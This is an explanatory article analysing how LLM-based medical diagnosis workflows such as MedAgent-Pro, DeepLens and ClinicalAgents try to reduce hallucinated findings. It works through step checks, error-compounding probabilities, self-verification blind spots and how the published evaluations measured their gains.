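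Specialized tools then do much of the measuring. A segmentation tool marks which pixels of an image belong to a structure, and short programs calculate sizes and ratios from the marked areas. Because the numbers come from the pixels rather than the wording of the question, an invented image finding is less likely. An inaccurate outline will still produce a false measurement, which can look trustworthy when given to two decimal places. For findings that need description rather than measurement, the vision-language model reads the image directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these readings remain prone to hallucination.

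After each step, the system gives the result one of three statuses:

- Complete means that the result is one of the indicators on the list.
- Continue means that the result is only an intermediate one and the model rates it as reliable. It becomes the input for the next step.
- Terminate means that the result is an intermediate one and the model rates it as unreliable. The chain of steps stops there.

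The reliability rating takes into account the quality of the input and the plausibility of the result. Checking each step should keep an early error from spreading, but in the workflow Wang and colleagues define, an indicator is marked Complete without this rating. For example, the workflow checks an outline of the optic nerve but not a ratio that code computes from it. The missing check matters little for simple arithmetic, but it matters more for bleeding, which is also an indicator and which the model reports from looking at a photograph. The readings most prone to hallucination can therefore reach the final score unchecked.

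Once the chains have ended, the model gives each completed indicator a weight, guided by the written guideline. The risk score is the weighted sum

ρ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is the result for an indicator and w is its weight. In their first version, Wang and colleagues set v to 1 for an abnormal result, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a normal one. The system reports the disease if the score reaches a threshold, θ, and otherwise reports that the patient is healthy. The sum makes every completed indicator count, whereas a model that receives all the results at once often bases its conclusion on only some of them.

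### A glaucoma case

The optic disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the optic cup is a hollow at the disc's center. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibers, so the rim of tissue around the cup thins and the cup grows. In their first version, Wang and colleagues used four indicators visible in a photograph of the back of the eye: the ratio of the cup's height to the disc's height, the thickness of the rim, atrophy (wasting of tissue) around the disc, and bleeding on the disc.

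Suppose one such photograph is the only item in a patient's file. The patient's results, the weights and the thresholds in this example are illustrative.

The model drops the steps that need OCT or a visual field test. A segmentation tool outlines the cup and the disc, and the model rates both outlines as reliable, so they get the status Continue. Code then measures a cup height of 330 pixels and a disc height of 500 pixels. The ratio is 0.66, which is abnormal if the cut-off is 0.6. Code also measures the rim, which in a healthy eye is usually thickest at the bottom, followed by the top, the nose side and the temple side. This patient's rim is thinner at the bottom than at the top, so it is abnormal too. The vision-language model reports no atrophy, but it describes a small red mark without making clear whether the mark is a bleed.

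| Indicator | Result | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-to-disc ratio | Abnormal | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Rim thickness | Abnormal | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Atrophy around the disc | Normal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Bleeding on the disc | Uncertain | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports glaucoma.

Now suppose that glare covers part of the photograph and the model rates the outline of the cup as unreliable. The status Terminate ends that chain. The ratio and the rim thickness both depend on the outline, so they drop out of the score, leaving only atrophy and bleeding. If the model scales up the remaining weights to total 1, they become 2/3 and 1/3. The score is then 0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and the system reports that the patient is healthy.

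The step check kept doubtful measurements out of the score, but a poor photograph has changed the same eye's result from "glaucoma" to "healthy". The decision rule has only two outcomes, so a score that is low because evidence was lost gives the same result as a low score from a normal eye. The workflow has avoided a possible false finding but made an omission instead. A developer could fix this with a rule that withholds the diagnosis when the most important indicator is missing.

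Dividing a diagnosis into steps can also turn a cautious statement into a firm one, as happened in a worked case in the first version of the paper. The model that read the image wrote only that an unclear boundary "may" be related to atrophy, but the next step, which summarized the findings, recorded atrophy as abnormal. The score gave weights of 0.3 to the ratio, 0.3 to the rim, 0.2 to atrophy and 0.2 to bleeding. With the ratio and atrophy abnormal, the rim normal and bleeding uncertain, the formula gives 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.60. The figure shows 0.65, but both values are above the threshold of 0.4. If atrophy had been recorded as uncertain, it would have added 0.1 instead of 0.2, for a score of 0.50. The diagnosis would have been the same, but in a closer case, recording atrophy as abnormal could have changed it.

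### One model in most of the roles

In the July 2025 version of *MedAgent-Pro*, GPT-4o writes the guideline, lists the indicators, draws up the plan, selects the steps that can run, reads signs that no tool measures, rates the intermediate results and sets the weights. The version published in 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICLR calls the check "evidence-based reflection". Under the July rules, the same vision-language model does the check and much of the reasoning, so the check is not an independent review.

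The model's rating of an outline is at least partly independent, because a separate segmentation tool drew the outline. But Wang and colleagues use segmentation tools because vision-language models perceive fine detail poorly, and the step check relies on a vision-language model to detect wrong outlines. It may catch an optic cup outlined in the wrong part of the eye but miss an outline that is 20% too tall. When the model rates an intermediate description it wrote, the same misreading can affect both the description and the rating. *CARE* (2026) describes an alternative that uses separate specialized models and reviews the answer. This should make shared mistakes less likely, though models with similar training can still make the same ones.

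The model also sets the weights after the patient's results are available, and nothing in the formula prevents it from giving a large weight to whichever finding supports the diagnosis it already favors. Setting the weights during disease-level planning would rule this out.

Summing the results also fails to reveal contradictions between them. If the segmentation tool produces a ratio of 0.66 while the vision-language model describes a small, healthy cup, the system adds both results to the score without checking which is wrong. *RadAgents* (2026) reports that medical systems rarely detect such conflicts between tools, and presents a chest X-ray workflow that retrieves further evidence to resolve them.

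A system can reach a wrong conclusion even from correct measurements. In another example from their first version, Wang and colleagues show the system's output for a 47-year-old man with suspected heart disease. His left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, ejected only 26% of its blood with each beat and was 62 mm wide (the normal range is 42–58 mm). The system concluded that he probably had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. A weak, enlarged ventricle fits dilated cardiomyopathy better, although late-stage hypertrophic disease can look like this. If the measurements were right, this is probably a reasoning failure. The accuracy test in that version would not have detected it, because it checked only whether a patient had heart disease, and both diagnoses count as "yes".

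### A table of facts instead of a plan

Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, describe a workflow for written cases that uses a small medical language model. Its first stage sorts the case into a table with separate fields for present findings, explicitly absent findings, tests, the timeline, demographics and other context. Later stages treat this table as the only source of truth about the patient. For the invented woman with pneumonia, fever and cough would go under present findings, the old embolism would go in the timeline, and the field for tests would contain no blood count. The table would therefore give later stages no support for her "raised white cell count".

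The model next receives a short background note drawn from the medical literature. The note must not include disease names or citations, partly so that the number of papers about a disease does not sway the diagnosis. The model also receives "pattern triggers", rules of thumb for choosing possible diagnoses. Bayeshi and colleagues describe these as generic, but the examples from their published run name particular diseases, such as bullous lichen planus of the nails. A trigger like this could help with a rare disease, or it could add to the shortlist a diagnosis that the patient's findings do not suggest.

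The model then lists about four candidate diagnoses, each with a score from 1 to 10 and a short reason. It compares them in a memo, where every point for or against a candidate must begin with an exact quotation from the fact table. If the table contains no relevant fact, the model must write "unknown". The software deletes any point whose quotation does not match an entry. In the last stage, the model picks one candidate and is instructed not to add new facts. If no candidate is adequate, it must answer that the evidence is insufficient and name the most important missing findings. MedAgent-Pro's decision rule has no option for insufficient evidence.

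Matching quotations against the table is a stricter check than MedAgent-Pro's reliability rating because it does not depend on a model's judgment. But the software does not compare the quotations with the original case, so if the first stage wrongly enters "raised white cell count", every later stage can quote the error and pass the check. Bayeshi and colleagues acknowledge that extraction errors can spread. Their format checks can catch a missing field but not a false entry in the right format. The quotation check can also delete a true point because the model paraphrased it, which replaces a risk of hallucination with a risk of omission.

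In the published run, the patient was a man in his 50s with painful mouth sores, repeated infections and a thymoma (a tumor of the thymus, an organ of the immune system). DeepLens chose Good syndrome, an immune deficiency that occurs with thymoma. According to the original case, he had lost 5 kg because the sores made it hard to eat. The final answer cites "Weight loss due to impaired intake from oral lesions" as "verbatim support", but this wording is not in the original case and leaves out the amount. It may well match the fact table, but a verbatim match to the table doesn't guarantee a match to the patient's record.

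The answer also links the weight loss to immunodeficiency, although the quotation gives the sores as the cause. An indirect link is defensible, since the answer attributes the sores to an immune reaction caused by the thymoma. But an exact match doesn't show whether a quotation supports the conclusion beside it. The printed part of the comparison memo is also in ordinary paragraphs, without the quotations that the rules require, so a filter that removes points with unmatched quotations may have no effect on it.

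### Matching the parts to the errors

The table lists the parts of each system that address the types of error described in the first section, and the errors that can still occur.

| Type of error | MedAgent-Pro | DeepLens | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented patient fact | Drops steps without input data | Requires quotations from the fact table | A mistake about which data exist, or a false entry in the table |
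| False or outdated medical claim | Bases the plan on retrieved passages | Supplies a note based on retrieved abstracts | Errors in the source or in the model's summary |
| Fabricated source | Retrieves passages from a real collection | Lists the titles of retrieved papers | A real source that does not support the claim |
| False premise in the question | No specific part | No specific part | The wrong disease to test for, or a false statement in the case |
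| Image finding that is not there | Measures with segmentation tools | Not applicable, since it works from text | Bad outlines, and findings that the model reads directly |
| Faulty causal or temporal inference | Combines indicators in a weighted sum | Weighs evidence for and against each candidate | Poor weights, or a true fact that does not support the conclusion |
| Omission | Checks the same indicators in every patient | Has separate fields for absent findings, tests and timeline | Evidence from terminated steps, or facts missing from the table |

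The clearest gap is the handling of false premises. If a doctor's note wrongly states that the patient has no allergies, DeepLens will record allergies as an absent finding in its fact table. The error will then persist, because the final answer must not contradict an absent finding. The fabricated advice that the Mount Sinai researchers inserted into discharge summaries could enter the table in the same way.

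Faulty inference may matter more in practice, since physicians blamed it for most of the hallucinations that Kim and colleagues still found after chain-of-thought prompting. DeepLens's timeline comes closest to addressing this. In the enalapril case, the timeline would show that the cough came first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's output had also included that fact without applying it, so a list of dates is not enough. DeepLens would need a rule rejecting any explanation in which the cause begins after its effect, much as it already rejects a diagnosis contradicted by the absence of a finding.

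## What probability predicts when a diagnosis is divided into steps

Dividing a diagnosis into steps adds chances to catch errors, but also chances to make them. Basic probability shows how accurate the steps, and any checks between them, must be for the division to make the final diagnosis more accurate.

### How accurate each step has to be

Suppose that a workflow has n steps and that each is right with probability p, regardless of what happens in the others. If every step must be right for the diagnosis to succeed, the probabilities multiply:

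P(all steps right) = pⁿ

If each of six steps is right 95% of the time, all six are right in 0.95⁶ = 73.5% of cases, so a single pass that is right 80% of the time would do better. To beat that single pass, each of the six steps must be right more than about 96.35% of the time, which is the sixth root of 0.80. With ten steps, each would need to be right more than about 97.8% of the time.

A single pass also involves finding facts, recalling medical knowledge and combining the two, so errors can accumulate there as well. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the same kind of product to argue against single passes, on the grounds that they can also overload the model at individual steps. Dividing a diagnosis therefore helps if it makes each step more accurate, for instance by replacing a model's visual estimate with a measurement. Giving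 the same model the same work in six separate prompts may not improve accuracy.

### What a step check adds

Now add a check after every step. It catches a wrong result with probability d and wrongly stops a correct one with probability f. Take p = 0.95, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. At each step, the workflow continues in two situations:

- The result is right and passes: p(1 − f) = 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025
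- The result is wrong and passes: (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

The chance of continuing is the sum, 0.9125. All six steps pass in 0.9125⁶ = 57.7% of cases, and all six are right and pass in 0.9025⁶ = 54.0%. Accuracy among completed cases is therefore 54.0 / 57.7, or about 94%, but the workflow stops in the other 42% of cases. (This assumes that an undetected error does not change how later steps and checks behave.)

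If the check catches only 30% of errors, the chance that a step goes wrong and still passes is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. The chance of continuing rises to 0.9375 per step, and accuracy among completed cases falls to 0.9025⁶ / 0.9375⁶, or about 80%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Completed, all steps right | Completed with an error | Stopped | Accuracy among completed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 735 | 265 | 0 | 73.5% |
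| d = 0.8, f = 0.05 | 540 | 37 | 423 | 93.6% |
| d = 0.3, f = 0.05 | 540 | 139 | 321 | 79.6% |

The two checks stop 195 cases that the workflow would have got right. If a doctor takes over the stopped cases, the result is lost time rather than a wrong diagnosis. But a developer who reports only the 93.6% hides that the workflow left two in five cases unanswered. MedAgent-Pro's check ends one chain of steps instead of the whole case, so a needless stop there can result in missing evidence.

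A workflow could also repeat a rejected step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, proved that retries reduce the number of stopped cases without making the accepted results any more reliable. With up to three attempts per step, the share of cases stopped in the d = 0.8 example would fall from 42% to about 0.4%, while accuracy among completed cases would stay at 93.6%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they would not be if each one relied on the same blurred photograph.

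Liu and colleagues also calculated how reliable the accepted results must be. To guarantee that all six steps are right in 95% of cases, fewer than about 0.85% of accepted results can be wrong. In the example, 1.1% are wrong (0.01 / 0.9125), so no number of retries would guarantee 95%. The calculation does not require the steps to be independent, only that each step is accurate enough when all the earlier ones were right.

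### Checks that share the model's blind spots

Some models catch errors in their own answers at a rate close to d = 0.3. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open vision-language models answer medical image questions and then judge those answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, which makes d about 0.29. Their balanced accuracy implies that they also rejected about 16% of correct answers. With these values and p = 0.95, a six-step workflow would stop in two-thirds of cases and be right in only 77% of the rest, barely better than with no check.

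All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptances to 39.5% on average by having the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish the answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. However, the same calculation from balanced accuracy puts false rejections at about 38%. In the six-step example, accuracy among completed cases would rise to 82%, but only about 5% of cases would be completed. A check this strict makes more sense at one critical step than at all six.

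Repeating a weak check has limits too. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a check that catches 70% of errors on average and never rejects a correct answer, starting from answers of which half are wrong. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be right. If the checks had a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be right, because errors that pass one check are more likely to pass the next. If the model can never detect half of its errors, Han's formula implies that a step with p = 0.95 would be right at most 97.4% of the time after any number of checks, and six such steps would all be right at most about 86% of the time. Han tested the theory on simulated data, so the correlation of 0.3 is an assumption.

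Han recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks. Changing the model only partly helps. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), an analysis of more than 350 models found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports that even an unrelated checker catches fewer errors from a strong model, because those errors are subtler.

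A model can still usefully check its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the checker can focus on one claim and compare several attempts that disagree. The value of d also depends on the type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect, since there is no false sentence to find. If a patient has an allergy, a check could therefore catch the sentence "she has no allergies" but miss a treatment plan that never mentions the allergy.

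### Clustered errors, repairs and spare evidence

The formula pⁿ can also be too pessimistic. Suppose each of six steps is wrong in 5% of cases. The share of cases with no error is 95% if the errors always occur together, perhaps because a blurred photograph spoils every measurement, and 70% if they never occur together. Assuming independence, as the formula does, gives 73.5%, close to the worst possible result.

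For a given average accuracy per step, p, clustered errors raise the chance that all n steps are right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calls the formula an "intuition pump" and warns that clustering can also push success below pⁿ. But an early mistake that spoils later steps reduces success by lowering p.

Later steps can also correct errors made in earlier ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that models often revise earlier interpretations as they write, and that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens. A workflow allows such corrections only if later steps still have access to the original evidence. DeepLens's later stages rely on the fact table, so they have little chance of correcting a false entry in it.

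Many diagnoses don't need every finding to be right. If three independent indicators are each right 80% of the time and the conclusion needs only two of them to be right, it is right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 89.6% of cases, while all three indicators are right in only 51.2%. The four indicators in the glaucoma example are not independent, however, because a single bad outline of the optic cup could make two of them wrong.

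Extra evidence can keep the final diagnosis correct even when one finding is false, but the false finding stays in the report. In such a workflow, pⁿ is a better estimate of the share of cases without errors than of the share with a correct diagnosis.

### When to check

The basic calculation treats every check as equally good, but an error may become harder to detect as later steps build on it. Suppose a model invents a white cell count of 15,000 for the woman with pneumonia. A program can compare that number with her record. If the next two steps replace it with "marked inflammatory response" and then "severe bacterial infection", the program no longer has a number to compare.

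Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this idea on financial reports in *The Hallucination Snowball*. One model instance extracted figures from company filings, and others calculated changes, wrote a narrative and reviewed it. Each later instance saw only the text from the one before it. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions right after extraction, shifting most by 15–40%. They describe an error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and "invisible". Without the source documents, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the errors at the first stage, 60.4% at the second, 53.2% at the third and 50.9% at the fourth.

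In a separate experiment, a program compared numbers with reference values at each handoff. It missed 24.6% of the errors at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. Altered figures survived into 60.7% of final outputs without any check, 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff. (These are shares of the 346 altered figures.)

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a system verifies matters more than whether it does. Their experiment does not fully isolate timing, because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks also passed corrections on to the next step. A final check that could send a report back for correction might have done much better. The decline in GPT-4o's detection rate is cleaner evidence about timing, since it involved no corrections.

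Their model multiplies the three miss rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) and predicts that 10.6% of errors will survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. They attribute the gap to reformatted numbers, but the checks also missed many of the same errors. Independent checks with these miss rates would together catch 89.4% of errors. The actual figure was 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first check caught alone. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from that first check, which covered the raw facts.

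About a third of the hallucinations the checks caught became omissions, because the wrong figure was removed but not replaced with the correct one. The rates may differ in medicine, where a program can match a laboratory value more easily than a description of an X-ray.

Late errors can do more damage than early ones. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted identical errors at different points in a model's written reasoning, and the late ones harmed the final answer more. This is compatible with the financial experiment if an early mistake becomes harder to spot as the work continues but leaves more time to correct it.

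### An estimate from three clinics

In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) applied pⁿ to data from working clinics. Their company, MedFlow, ran an early version of its workflow software at three sites during 2025, and 97.08% of 8,728 runs completed. If each run were independent and equally reliable, a workflow that needed five of them would complete about 86% of the time (0.9708⁵), and one that needed ten would complete about 74% of the time.

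A run counted as complete if the software created an order in the patient's electronic record, so these figures don't measure diagnostic accuracy. Most failures came from missing permissions or faulty records. Each run included only one measured operation, so the rates for five and ten operations are extrapolations. The prototype also lacked the formal verification that the paper proposes.

The success rate was 98.96% at one clinic and 88.90% at another, which undermines the assumption of a single success probability p. Five operations would all succeed about 95% of the time at the first clinic and 56% at the second. A failed order also produces an error in the log, whereas a hallucinated finding usually does not.

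### Does dividing the task discourage guessing?

The calculations so far take p as given, but p depends partly on whether a model guesses when it lacks information. Most tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Dividing the task into steps leaves the incentive to guess in place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it also applies when a test scores each subpart as right or wrong. A model that developers have tuned to guess has the same tendency at every step, so a six-step workflow may give it six opportunities to guess instead of one.

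Scoring only the final diagnosis can even favor a workflow without checks. In the d = 0.8 example, the unchecked workflow earns 73.5 points per 100 cases and the checked one earns 54.0, although checking cuts the number of completed cases with an error from 26.5 to 3.7. (This treats any error in the chain as a wrong diagnosis.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a model should answer only when it is more than t = 75% sure, a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. With that penalty, the unchecked workflow scores 73.5 − 3 × 26.5 = −6.0, and the checked one scores 54.0 − 3 × 3.7 = 42.9. The checked workflow scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about 0.85 points per error.

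In another test, four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, used a simple check on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they did not. The check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have left it out.

A workflow can limit guessing without retraining the model if ordinary software skips any step that lacks data, because the model is then never prompted to answer that step. In MedAgent-Pro, the model itself decides whether to skip a step, so its tendency to guess can affect that decision too.

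## What developers found when they tested their own workflows

Most developers test a workflow by comparing its final diagnoses with those of a simpler system built on the same model. These comparisons show large gains in accuracy but don't measure whether the workflow also invents fewer facts. A few groups have counted false statements directly.

### MedAgent-Pro against GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues tested MedAgent-Pro on four datasets, using GPT-4o as the underlying model. REFUGE2 contains photographs of the back of the eye for diagnosing glaucoma, and MITEA contains three-dimensional ultrasound scans of the heart. They also took 442 chest X-ray cases from 100 patients in MIMIC, a collection of hospital data, and tested for up to 12 conditions in each. The last dataset has 992 multiple-choice cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

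| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o alone | MedAgent-Pro | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma (REFUGE2) | Balanced accuracy | 56.4% | 90.4% | 34.0 |
| Heart disease (MITEA) | Balanced accuracy | 56.8% | 77.8% | 21.0 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC), average | Balanced accuracy | 58.3% | 72.0% | 13.7 |
| NEJM cases | Accuracy | 70.9% | 81.7% | 10.8 |

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so GPT-4o could barely tell a glaucomatous eye from a healthy one. Much of the 34-point gain comes from replacing it with tools that measure the optic nerve. The gain was smallest on the NEJM cases, where GPT-4o did fairly well by itself.

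The heart disease comparison was also uneven. GPT-4o cannot process three-dimensional scans, so Wang and colleagues gave it three random slices from each scan and averaged the results of ten draws. The workflow could measure the ejection fraction (the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat), which nobody could calculate reliably from three random slices. Some of the 21 points may therefore reflect better input.

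The workflow did worse than GPT-4o alone on one chest X-ray task, detecting edema (a build-up of fluid in the lungs), with a balanced accuracy of 59.2% against 61.2%. This may be partly because edema has to be judged by eye. An enlarged heart can be identified from a simple ratio of widths, and the workflow raised the score for that task from 64.3% to 74.2%. However, doctors also find fractures by eye, and the score for fractures rose from 56.3% to 68.5%, so there must be some other reason as well.

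In *MedRSI*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the released MedAgent-Pro software and got 89.6% for glaucoma and 77.1% for heart disease, within a percentage point of the original scores. Wu also worked on MedAgent-Pro, so this was not an independent replication. The rerun again used GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, so it does not show whether the workflow would help a current model as much.

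The same group also tested MedAgent-Pro on new patients from two eye centers. The 486 test eyes usually came with a photograph, an OCT scan and a visual field test. MedAgent-Pro scored 79.2% and GPT-4o 68.4%, a gap of 10.8 points instead of 34. Many of the workflow's errors were in eyes where the tests disagreed, for example where the optic disc looked normal but the patient had begun to lose part of the visual field. A conventional neural network the researchers trained for this task scored 87.8%.

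### Which parts of the workflow helped

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They started with GPT-4o alone and added the parts one at a time. The table gives the balanced accuracy at each stage.

| Parts in use | Glaucoma | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Planning added | 75.9% | 63.3% |
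| Measurement tools added | 88.5% | 73.4% |
| Step check added | 90.4% | 77.8% |

The step check is the part that most directly targets unsupported claims, and it added the least, at 1.9 points for glaucoma and 4.4 points for heart disease.

The order of the additions affects these numbers. A plan and a measurement tool both direct the system to the optic cup, so whichever is added first gets credit for any improvement either could have produced. Wang and colleagues did not test the tools without the plan, or the plan with a step check but no tools. Other developers remove one part at a time from the finished system. *MeDxAgent* (2026) reports 57.4% accuracy for a full consultation workflow and 54.4–56.0% with any one of four parts missing. This method tends to understate each part's contribution, because the remaining parts can compensate for the missing one.

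Other developers ran two experiments using tools without MedAgent-Pro's plan, and the results conflict. Wu and colleagues started with a general-purpose software agent, also running on GPT-4o, that had no medical tools and scored 56.2% for glaucoma. After each batch of patients, the agent reviewed its errors and built new tools to correct them. After five rounds, it had one tool that outlined the optic cup and disc and another that calculated their ratio, and it scored 80.9%.

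Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, gave a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the outlines and ratios from three existing segmentation tools. On 400 REFUGE2 photographs, its balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 63.6% to 62.7%. The measurements turned 178 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. (The score hardly moved, presumably because the same measurements also helped the model recognize more of the sick eyes, which are a small group but count for half of balanced accuracy.)

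The quality of the tools probably explains much of the difference. The outlining tool in Wu and colleagues' agent was trained on 600 REFUGE2 images with reference outlines, while Zhang and colleagues used tools not adapted to this dataset. The model's accuracy was 83% when all three measurements were right, 61% when one was wrong, and below 50% when two or three were wrong.

The same study suggests why MedAgent-Pro's step check added so little. Zhang and colleagues had a second instance of Qwen3-VL-8B compare each outline with the photograph, without seeing the first instance's reasoning. The second instance rejected about 80% of the wrong measurements and 13–24% of the correct ones, and balanced accuracy rose to 73.0%. Removing the same number at random gave 63.7%, so the gain depended on which measurements were removed. On chest X-rays, where the tools were more reliable, the check raised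 the score only from 82.1% to 83.7%.

An ablation therefore measures a check's value only for the errors that occur in that test. MedAgent-Pro's check may have added only 1.9 points because it was weak, or because there were few bad outlines to catch.

### Whether higher accuracy meant fewer hallucinations

The ablation also includes F1 scores, which combine the share of sick patients a system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are right. For glaucoma, F1 was 36.5% with planning alone, 71.0% with the tools and 76.4% with the step check. In Wu and colleagues' REFUGE2 test images, 11.5% of eyes had glaucoma. If the original experiment had a similar share, these scores imply that about 23% of the positive diagnoses were right with planning alone, 62% with the tools and 69% with the full workflow.

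The tools therefore helped mostly by reducing false alarms. A false diagnosis of glaucoma probably often came with a description of damage not visible in the photograph, so the tools may also have reduced invented findings. But Wang and colleagues did not count them, and GPT-5's results on the 230 scans show that accuracy and invented findings can rise together.

Clinicians rated MedAgent-Pro's answers on glaucoma and chest X-rays from 1 to 5 for relevance, comprehensiveness, clinical reliability, coherence of reasoning and clarity of language, and its answers scored higher than the single models' on all five. An obvious invention would probably lower an answer's rating for clinical reliability, but that rating doesn't show how many statements were false, and an invented finding can even make an answer seem more comprehensive.

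In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with VisionUnite, a model specialized in eye images, for the findings that no tool measures, such as bleeding on the optic disc. Balanced accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. They call the improvement marginal and conclude that a general model is good enough for this task. But the 2.5-point gain is larger than the step check's, so the workflow must have left errors in GPT-4o's visual descriptions that affected diagnoses.

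### Could extra computation explain the gains?

A workflow calls its model many times, so it might do better only because it has more attempts. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Clinical Agents*. Their system, ClinicalAgents, has a controlling model that chooses which specialist agent acts next and goes back a stage when evidence is missing. They used 2,023 cases with images from the MedChain benchmark, where each case has five linked tasks: choosing a hospital department, ordering tests, interpreting the results, making a diagnosis and planning treatment. All the systems in the table ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

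| System | Average score (0 to 1) | Tokens per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pipeline, one run | 0.4521 | not given | not given |
| Simple pipeline, vote over three runs | 0.4573 | 45,265 | $0.12 |
| Simple pipeline, vote over seven runs | 0.4583 | 104,733 | $0.30 |
| ClinicalAgents | 0.5107 | 23,438 | $0.07 |

Taking a majority vote over seven runs improved the score by 0.006. A vote cannot correct a misreading that recurs in every run. ClinicalAgents improved the score by 0.059 with less than a quarter of the tokens, which is good evidence that repetition alone does not explain its gain.

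The result doesn't rule out every other use of extra computation. Majority voting suits multiple-choice answers better than free-text reports, and Ge and colleagues did not test a single long attempt with the same number of tokens. ClinicalAgents could also look up guidelines and similar past cases from the benchmark, which the repeated pipeline could not. Without access to these, it still scored 0.4962 and kept about three-quarters of the full gain, so most of the improvement came from how the system organized the work.

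The "simple pipeline" is also a structured workflow, with five fixed stages. Ge and colleagues also list GPT-5.2 as a single model, but its scores match the pipeline's to four decimal places on every task. The experiment therefore compares a flexible workflow with a fixed one, and does not include a result for GPT-5.2 answering a whole case in one pass.

The average score also makes it hard to see how little the diagnoses improved. ClinicalAgents gained most in ordering tests, where its overlap with the reference list rose from 0.387 to 0.482. An automated judge scored the diagnoses on a scale of 1 to 5, and their average rose only from 2.88 to 2.99.

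That small rise is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. When the system's first diagnosis was wrong, it went back for more evidence in 83% of cases and eventually reached the right diagnosis in 64%. Ge and colleagues do not report how often it started with the right diagnosis and then abandoned it. Frequent reversals of this kind would explain the small net gain, but so would a pipeline that already avoided most of the same mistakes.

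None of the MedChain scores counts hallucinated claims. The closest is the score for interpreting test results, which compares the written image report with a reference. It rose from 0.428 to 0.480, but a report can score higher by adding correct findings without removing false ones.

### DeepLens and the 36-point gain

DeepLens, which turns a case into a table of facts, has the largest published gain among these workflows. Bayeshi and colleagues tested it on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark of 915 difficult written cases, and it gave the correct diagnosis in 60.14% of them. The small medical model it runs on scored 23.99% without the workflow, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model, scored 50.44%. All five researchers work at John Snow Labs, which makes both DeepLens and the small model. Two automated judges marked the answers and agreed 86–87% of the time.

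Bayeshi and colleagues attribute the 36 points to "workflow design alone". But the workflow also gave the model new material, including summaries from a search of more than 200 million scholarly records and diagnostic rules of thumb. A fair test of the workflow's structure would give the single model the same summaries and rules. Bayeshi and colleagues recommend switching off retrieval and the rules one at a time to measure what each contributes, but they report no such results.

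The added material could also have leaked answers. The printed example has captions for four figures, which suggests that it came from a published case report that a search of the medical literature might find. Banning disease names from the summaries reduces this risk, but the ban does not cover the rules of thumb. One rule from the example run mentions an overlap of three rare blistering diseases, and the paper's list of cases that no model solved includes a nearly identical overlap. The rules may have been written from benchmark cases, though this similarity does not prove it, and Bayeshi and colleagues do not explain where the rules came from.

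The baseline is also odd, because the 7-billion-parameter model without the workflow beat the company's own 78-billion-parameter model, which scored 14.15%. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) Bayeshi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have had more general training, which diluted their medical knowledge. They also mention answers that a program cannot reliably read and score, so formatting may be another cause. A workflow that forces every answer into a fixed format would fix that problem without improving the diagnosis.

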